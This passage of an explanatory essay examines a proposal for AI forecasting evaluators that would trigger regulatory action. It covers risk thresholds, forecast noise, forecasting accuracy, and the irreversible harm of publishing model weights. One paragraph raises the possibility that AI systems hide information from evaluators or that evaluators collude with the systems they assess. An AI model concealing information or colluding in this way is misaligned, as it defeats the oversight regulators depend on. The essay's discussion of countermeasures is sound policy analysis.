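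The predictions would have to be as precise as contracts on a prediction market. In one of Abaluck's examples, OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The evaluators would forecast the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 and that access to GPT-7 contributed substantially to it.

The proposal therefore states a prediction and an indicator in advance, but only part of a decision rule. Abaluck says a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly call for action, but leaves the threshold to further analysis.

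The choice matters partly because forecasts fluctuate. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and an evaluator's monthly forecasts vary around 0.8% with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the fluctuations are independent, at least one forecast will cross the threshold within a year 87% of the time, even if the risk stays the same. Averaging forecasts from four independent evaluators would reduce this to 24%. But evaluators built on similar models may make the same errors, and a headline figure based on the highest of several risks would cross the threshold more often.

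It is also unclear whether AI systems forecast well enough. In Abaluck's analysis, the best language models are now about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters. Inside information might help. He wants human forecasters to supplement the AI evaluators until the AI evaluators are as accurate. A company or an AI system might hide information from the evaluators, or the evaluators might collude with the systems they assess. Abaluck suggests audits, penalties for concealment and a mix of evaluators from different sources, but accepts that these cannot entirely prevent evasion.

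Even an honest evaluator would be hard to check. If no disaster follows a pause, nobody can tell whether the pause prevented one. Abaluck would therefore test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. As with human forecasters, skill at predicting these events may not carry over to catastrophes.

Regulators also could not tell from the forecasts which intervention would help. Abaluck acknowledges that regulators would ideally know how much each option would change the risk, but his evaluators would forecast the risk if nothing changed. A high forecast can justify stopping, but choosing a safeguard would still require separate predictions of each one's effect.

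### Irreversible harm and learning by deployment

Managers of the mallard programme can tolerate mistakes because a bad season is usually reversible. If hunters kill too many birds one year, managers can shorten the next season. In AI, the harm from a mistake depends much more on how the developer releases the model.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safeguard has a flaw causing harm worth 20 a year, and that the developer will discover any flaw after one year. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it, and the expected harm is

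0.1 × 20 = 2

If the developer has published the model's weights, it learns about the flaw as quickly as it otherwise would but cannot act on it, because people can keep running their copies. If they do so for ten years, the expected harm is 20, and publication would need to bring at least 18 in extra benefits to make up for this.

A gradual release limits the damage from flaws that appear early, but small pilots reveal little about rare harms. If 10,000 people use a model and none comes to serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 10,000. A rate that high would mean 270,000 cases among 900 million users. The people in the pilot also bear the experiment's risks, often without having agreed to take part, while most of the benefits go to others.

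Another difficulty is that AI changes quickly. The mallard programme's method of updating assumes that the best model of the population stays the best, or changes slowly enough for the weights to keep up. A safeguard that takes six months to evaluate may by then be protecting a different AI model against different attacks. Faster indicators help, as does repeating the old tests on each new model, but some changes will still happen too quickly to evaluate in time.

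Waiting for results is the wrong way to learn about harms that society could not recover from. Touzet and colleagues surveyed five fields, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events considered unacceptable.

AI developers could likewise experiment with filters, warnings and access rules within limits that they would keep even if a forecast were favourable. For example, they might never publish the weights of a model that fails a specified biosecurity test. But a badly chosen limit may block a useful model for years, and nobody will observe whether releasing it would have caused harm. Developers can still learn about the limit without crossing it, through trials in closed laboratories and from near misses.
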